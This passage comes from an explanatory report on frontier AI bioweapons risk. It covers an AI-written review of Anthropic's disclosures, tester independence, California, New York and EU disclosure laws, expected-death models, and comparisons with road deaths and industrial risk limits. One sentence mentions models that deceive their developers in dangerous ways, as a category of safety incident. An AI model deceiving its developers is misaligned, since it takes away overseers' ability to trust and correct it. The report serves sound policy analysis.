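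The review also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. First, one passage was more reassuring than the company's records justified. Second, a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model described as among the most informative about alignment, when it could have given a more general description. The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

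The review was useful because an AI model can search far more internal material in 24 minutes than a visitor could in a week. Criticism that a company publishes against its own interest also deserves some weight. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its instructions and decided what it could read, so the reviewer's approval counts for much less than its objections. The review did not cover the section on weapons, where the failure of the contractor filters had just shown how wrong the company's account could be.

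### How independent are the testers?

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests and accepts no money from others. It says it discloses the funding in each public report, never makes payment depend on the result and gives developers no control over its work. It also has income from governments, so it can more easily risk displeasing any one funder. It has had a contract from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and belongs to a consortium that will spend three years helping the European Commission monitor CBRN risks from AI.

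Testers' dependence on companies for access is harder to avoid. A company that dislikes a tester's conclusions can choose another tester next time without giving a reason. OpenAI invited SecureBio back after the group criticized Sol, which reflects well on both. Still, outsiders can't know which tests a tester decided not to request, or whether it would have worded its findings differently if it had not wanted to be invited back.

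SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. It had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI provides updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its summary |

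Four days were enough to find the missing refusals but would not be enough for an uplift trial, which can take weeks even before anyone marks the results. OpenAI released the model four days after the final report, so a serious new finding at that stage would probably have delayed the release. SecureBio's own summary became public 15 days after the release.

Many of the people involved know one another's work well. STREAM has eight authors, of whom two were at SecureBio, two at METR and two at GovAI, and GovAI belongs to the same European consortium as SecureBio. This is natural in a small field and doesn't suggest dishonesty. But these groups are likely to share assumptions about which dangers matter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. SecureBio also has to keep many of its tests secret for the same reasons the companies do, so readers must take part of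 its work on trust as well.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for their budgets, and their staff may be able to use classified information. They also get unusual access to models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports hacking tests of both models with their cybersecurity safeguards off. The GPT-6 Astra card also lists what OpenAI describes as the institute's tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model. For weapons, a government has stronger reasons to keep its findings secret. It may also want its country's AI companies to succeed, so it may not be completely impartial.

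### What the law requires

Until recently, no law aimed specifically at frontier AI required developers to publish anything about weapons risk. California, New York and the European Union have each changed that, but their rules give regulators considerably more information than the public.

| Law | What the public gets | What goes to regulators | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, and reports of critical safety incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
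| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety framework and model disclosures much like California's | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | The full framework and model report, and reports of serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator |

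SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with any CBRN weapon, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped from the thresholds in their frameworks. The law's full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law does not apply to developers that use less computing than this, however capable their models are.

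The law requires the public summary to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require a company to involve any. It also requires far less detail than STREAM. A company could probably comply with a few paragraphs that leave out the number of questions, the human comparison and the margin of error. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the kind of material it removed and why. This partly addresses the problem of unexplained redactions.

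SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception matters in cases like Anthropic's February account of its filters, which the company did not know was wrong. A court would have to consider whether the company's belief was reasonable. Without the exception, companies would have a strong reason to say as little as possible, though the exception might also discourage them from looking too hard for their own mistakes.

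A faulty filter would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California law unless it led to harm. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophes that have begun, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. So the law might never have revealed the contractor failure. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2% of the revenue a company must exceed before the fullest duties apply. A large developer may worry more about damage to its reputation or a lawsuit from somebody harmed.

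New York's law closely follows California's after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing it in December 2025. The largest practical difference is that developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

The European rules are the most demanding. The AI Act is binding, and developers can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess CBRN risks for their most advanced models and to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Under the Act, the Commission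 could begin fining these developers in August 2026.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act if it offers its models in Europe, but it can show compliance in another way. This makes its disclosures harder to compare with the signatories'.

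## Can the risk be compared with everyday hazards?

People often judge an unfamiliar danger by comparing it with a familiar one, such as driving. The comparison needs a probability and an amount of harm for each danger. Both are easy to find for road accidents, which kill about 40,000 people in the US each year, or roughly one resident in 8,500. For weapons risk, developers mostly publish what a model can do and a rating in words. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low", which one reader might take to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance per year and another might take to mean one in a million.

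Developers are more specific about the size of the harm than about its probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses COVID-19 for comparison, and its February report cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closer to giving a probability in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He worries that AI could give many malicious people an easy way to kill millions, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". That could mean next year or in 500 years, and any comparison with annual road deaths depends on the timing.

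### From ability to expected deaths

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets out the usual calculation:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per successful attack

An analyst can estimate the risk AI adds by calculating expected deaths with and without AI and taking the difference. This requires four figures: how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed without AI, how much AI changes their chances, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Developers' tests mainly inform the third figure, and even an uplift trial measures how much AI helps with only part of the work. AI could also raise the first figure, because more people may attempt an attack if it looks easier.

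An attacker has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each stage. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50% chance of completing the first stage, planning, and chances of 10%, 10% and 20% at the next three. The chance of completing all four is 0.1%. A model that made success at planning certain would raise this only to 0.2%, while one that doubled the chance at every stage would raise it to 1.6%. Modest help throughout a project can therefore raise the chance of success more than perfect help with planning.

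Simple multiplication can also give too low an answer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that an attacker can complete some stages in more than one way. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

The paper applies the same formula to cyberattacks, where it can start from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year. That estimate is rough, ranging from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but new data can correct it. For large biological attacks, nobody has observed any of the three terms in modern times. A wrong estimate could go uncorrected indefinitely because no events would show it was wrong. The paper therefore gives no numerical estimate of biological risk.

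Others think a structured guess is better than none. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts first estimate what the risk would be with little or no use of AI, then judge how particular test results should change each term in the estimate. A computer draws a value for every term from the experts' ranges, combines the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the experts are, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

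### Past attacks

In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. Righetti (2025) estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The cult had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI's suspect was an anthrax researcher.

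These cases suggest that neither money nor expertise is enough to kill on a huge scale. But Aum's attack might have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, if the cult had released the sarin as it originally planned. The death toll was low partly because of poor planning, and a capable model might help with planning. Neither weapon spread from person to person, so the death tolls are also a poor guide to how many people an epidemic would kill.

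The rarity of attacks is more informative. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of the recipients attack anyone. Lack of motive, rather than lack of skill, must therefore prevent many attacks. If AI gives these skills to many more people, the danger depends on how many of them want to cause mass death.

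No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, but that is limited evidence about the risk. If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year, the probability of 50 years without one would be about 61%. At 0.15% a year, it would be 93%, and even at nearly 6% a year, it would be about 5%. The historical record is good evidence against a very high risk, but we can't use it to distinguish a yearly risk of one in 100 from one in 1,000. AI may also be changing the conditions that produced that record.

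### What forecasters expect

With so little historical data, researchers have asked experts for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI abilities and protections would change that chance.

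The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The experts gave the 1.5% figure while imagining a future model, so it isn't necessarily what they believe the risk is now. They might have expected a model with such a score to be useful in a laboratory, too. Hong and colleagues later found that models of that generation didn't measurably help novices complete the core work. An expert who knew both results might choose a number well below 1.5%, or might raise it again because stronger models have appeared since. The failed forecast about the test also shows that biological expertise doesn't make somebody good at predicting AI.

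The survey is more useful for estimating what protections could achieve. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With protections against jailbreaks and a law requiring DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders, the figure fell to 0.4%. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The lower estimate also assumes that developers keep the weights of frontier models closed, so it is less reassuring if open-weight models are only a few months behind.

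To turn these probabilities into expected deaths, a reader has to assume how many people an epidemic would kill. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, which assumes that every such epidemic kills only 100,000 people. If the average were 2.5 million, the rise would imply 30,000.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti fills in every term for one scenario, an attack by one to five people not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an attack as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. Anthropic cites his study in its February report as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks.

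He starts with three groups: about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a first degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For each group he estimates how many could make a known virus, how many of those could also obtain materials and avoid detection, and how many would want to. He then estimates the chance that the virus would spread and the number of deaths.

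His main AI scenario assumes that a model passes two tests. In a trial, it would raise the share of science graduates who could make a virus by ten percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. It would also help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges would consider satisfactory. The estimates assume no new safeguards.

| | Baseline | AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and avoid being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
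| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths if an epidemic starts | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths a year, median | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range for expected deaths | 146–35,000 | 1,200–305,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because biologists with doctorates account for most of the risk at the start. Righetti assumes they are about ten times as likely as other science graduates to attempt such an attack, partly because they know it is possible. Many of them already have the skill, so AI helps them less.

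The estimate of motive is the weakest part of Righetti's risk model. From known attempts to obtain such weapons, he estimates about one potential attacker per 100 million science graduates a year. When he uses attempts to assassinate US presidents as a guide to how often people try something so extreme, the figure is ten times higher. Public records are also incomplete. For one poison, they suggest about one US incident every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may know more, but an AI company can't find out by testing its model how many people want to cause an epidemic.

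Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined median was 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 8,000 in the AI scenario. Their agreement with Righetti's estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had read his draft and could have anchored on his figures. The reviewers also disagreed widely with each other, and for some terms in the model one person's entire 90% range lay above another's.

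The 14,000 figure describes what might happen if a model had certain abilities, and Righetti's median rises to 52,000 if AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses. Both figures are too high for a model that can't pass the tests, and no published trial has shown a ten-point rise in novices' success. For a model that can pass, they understate the total danger because they leave out states, larger groups such as Aum, and weapons that don't cause epidemics.

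### A comparison with road deaths

Suppose AI creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. Multiplying the two gives 1,000 expected deaths a year, so by this measure the risk is one-fortieth as large as that from US road traffic.

It is quite possible that the probability is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the expected number of deaths is 10 a year, comparable to a very minor hazard. If it is 1 in 100, the number is 100,000, two and a half times the US road toll. Righetti's own 90% range for expected deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. Within the range that one careful analyst considers plausible, then, the expected deaths could be fewer or more than those on US roads.

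The comparison also depends on the type of average. Righetti's headline figures are medians, so half of his simulated results are higher and half are lower. Expected deaths are a mean, which a few terrible outcomes can raise far above the median. If his results roughly follow a log-normal curve, a common shape when uncertain quantities multiply, his ranges imply means about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 in the AI scenario. The mean for the AI scenario would then be well above the US road toll, even though the median is well below it.

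Even with good numbers, it is easy to compare the wrong things. A pandemic would kill people all over the world, so it should be compared with road deaths worldwide, which the World Health Organization puts at about 1.2 million a year. Even 60,000 deaths looks fairly small against that total. For a decision about releasing a model, the relevant figure is the increase the release causes, not the total from all attacks.

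### What equal averages hide

A thousand deaths every year and ten million deaths once in 10,000 years have the same annual average, but a society would experience them very differently.

Road deaths are steady because they come from many separate crashes. If 40,000 deaths were independent, chance alone would usually move the yearly total by only about 200. Governments can count the deaths, notice when a junction is dangerous and check whether a new rule helps. In the pandemic example, the yearly total is almost always zero. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically differ from the average, is about 100,000 deaths, or 100 times the average. Someone who watched for 50 years would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no deaths and might conclude that there was no danger.

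Pandemic deaths also happen close together in time. Hospitals that can treat the victims of separate car crashes can't treat millions of infected people at once, and patients with other illnesses die because there is no room for them. Schools and businesses close. A count of direct deaths leaves out much of this damage, whereas the yearly number of road deaths comes from a society that has already adapted to cars.

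Drivers accept some risk in return for getting where they want to go, although pedestrians and children have less choice. People who have never used an AI model could die in an epidemic that somebody started with its help. They might still benefit from AI through new medicines, but nobody asked them whether the benefit was worth the risk.

A government that sets a speed limit too high can lower it later. A developer can withdraw a closed model, but it can't recall a released virus or model weights that people have already downloaded. A first successful attack might also inspire imitators. When a mistake may be permanent, waiting for better evidence is riskier than it is on the roads, where each year brings new evidence and the harm from waiting is known.

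### The older debate about comparing risks

People have argued about whether such comparisons are fair since at least the spread of nuclear power. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use the dangers people already live with to infer how much risk they accept. He concluded that they accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that offer the same benefit.

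As a rough illustration, a US resident's yearly chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,500. If people treated driving as a voluntary risk, Starr's ratio would put the limit for an involuntary risk at about 1 in 8.5 million. The invented pandemic, with 1,000 expected deaths among about 8.2 billion people, gives each person a risk of about 1 in 8.2 million, which is right at that limit even though it looked trivial beside road deaths. The 12,000 extra deaths in Righetti's main AI scenario would put the risk at about 12 times the limit.

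Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that some regulators have used similar reasoning, looking at the level of risk people accept in common activities like driving. The method's weakness is that people can tolerate a risk without approving of it. They may drive because there is no bus, or because they underestimate the danger.

The Reactor Safety Study, which a team led by Norman Rasmussen prepared for US nuclear regulators in 1975, made the most famous comparisons of this kind. The team broke possible reactor accidents into chains of failures, estimated the probability of each failure and multiplied the probabilities. The study's summary compared the resulting risk from 100 reactors with the risks from cars, fires, air crashes and meteorites. Nuclear power looked extremely safe, but the team had left sabotage out of its figures.

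In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the basic method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. One accident didn't prove the estimates wrong, but the comparisons had made them look far more certain than they were. Comparisons could easily make estimates of AI risk look too certain as well, since analysts have much less data on AI than Rasmussen's team had on valves and pumps.

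Psychologists then asked why the public remained unconvinced by such figures. In surveys that Paul Slovic and his colleagues published in 1979, members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The lay groups expected few deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year but thought a bad year could be disastrous. Slovic's later work found that people judge a hazard as riskier if it is involuntary, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or poorly understood, all of which apply to AI-assisted biological attacks.

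This finding supports both sides. People who want to save as many lives as possible can argue that dread leads people to spend too much on spectacular dangers and too little on ordinary ones. Others can reply that catastrophe and lack of consent are good reasons for concern, which a count of average deaths leaves out. The second argument is stronger for pandemics than for most hazards, because pandemics really do cause disruption and irreversible harm. But it doesn't justify unlimited caution, since the safeguards that block attackers also block some medical research.

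In 1988, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Slovic wrote a manual for managers of chemical plants who had to explain risks to their neighbours. They ranked types of comparison by how acceptable they thought the public would find them. Comparisons of the same risk at two times, of a risk with an official standard, and of different estimates of the same risk ranked near the top. Comparisons with unrelated hazards, such as telling people that a factory was safer than driving or smoking, came last. People tend to hear those as an attempt to make them accept the risk. Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the ranking in 1990 and found that it didn't predict which comparisons readers preferred, so it is best treated as advice based on experience.

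The advice still fits AI well. Comparing the risk with and without a model, or with and without safeguards, helps developers and others make decisions, such as whether to add a filter, in a way that a comparison with cars does not. The drop in the forecasters' estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% is useful for this purpose even if both numbers are too high.

Developers still have good reason to make the everyday comparison, at least privately, because it requires them to say what they mean by "low". Staff who believe that the yearly chance of ten million deaths is 1 in 100 should not be comfortable with that word. Comparing absolute numbers also guards against alarming ratios. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. "Seven times as likely" sounds less alarming once the reader learns that the starting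 point was 0.15%, although in this case the result is still serious.

Righetti uses cars as an analogy to argue for a proportionate response. He writes that even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year need to be weighed against other health priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics. Governments responded to dangerous cars by requiring seat belts rather than banning driving, and he recommends similarly targeted safeguards for AI. The analogy works for choosing a remedy but less well for deciding when to act, because governments had decades of crashes to learn from before they required seat belts.

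### Numerical limits in other industries

Regulators of some other dangerous technologies state in advance how much risk is too much. The table gives several limits that Koessler and colleagues collected.

| Field | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
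| Many industries | Death of any one exposed person | 1 in 1 million per year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss limits for an accident of the same size differ by a factor of 100,000, so there is no single standard to copy for AI. Each country has two figures, and a company whose risk falls between them typically has to reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

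Whether the invented pandemic's risk counts as acceptable depends on the kind of limit used. It gives each person in the world a risk of about 1 in 8.2 million a year, which is below the common individual limit of 1 in a million. But its yearly probability is 1 in 10,000, which the British transport rule treats as unacceptable for an accident killing 1,000 people, and the pandemic would kill 10,000 times as many. An individual limit works well for a factory with a few hundred neighbours, but poorly for a danger that is spread thinly over the whole world and could kill many people at once.

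Some regulators set much stricter probability limits for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule limits the probability of an accident killing ten people to 1 in 100,000 a year, and the limit becomes 100 times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths. For ten million deaths, the formula would give a limit of 1 in 100 quadrillion a year, which nobody could show that any human activity met. The Dutch regulator wrote the rule for nuclear plants, not global pandemics, but the example shows that a limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit.

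Aviation engineers can test parts, combine the results and check them against millions of flights. Their limit of one in a billion covers equipment failures, not deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and changes plans when one route is blocked. Nobody can calculate that behaviour from a component's failure rate, so even an excellent test of an AI filter wouldn't support an equally precise claim.

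*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these limits with practice in AI, where developers mostly use capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% on a criterion for setting a risk limit in terms of probability and severity. The developer's biological threshold described a model that could help a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent, but gave no probability that anyone would use the model this way.

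Koessler and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a regulator, or a company if no regulator does so, would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then use a model such as Righetti's to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and the company would set its capability threshold accordingly. Day-to-day decisions would still depend mainly on tests of ability, which are much more reliable than estimates of risk.

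Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. In Righetti's main scenario, a ten-point rise in graduates' success rate, along with the other changes he assumes, adds 0.9 points to that chance. If the relationship were roughly proportional, a rise of only about one point would reach the limit. A trial would need thousands of participants to detect so small a change. The regulator would then have to accept a looser limit, require safeguards before anyone had shown that AI could cause such a rise, or find better evidence than trials can provide.

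Fixing a limit in advance has the same advantage as fixing the threshold for a trial, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The uncertainty is so large that a convenient assumption about motive could lower the result tenfold without looking dishonest. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use outside assessors and have different people estimate different stages, so that no one person can skew the total. They also argue that regulators should set the limits, because most of the people who bear the risk are neither customers nor shareholders of the company.
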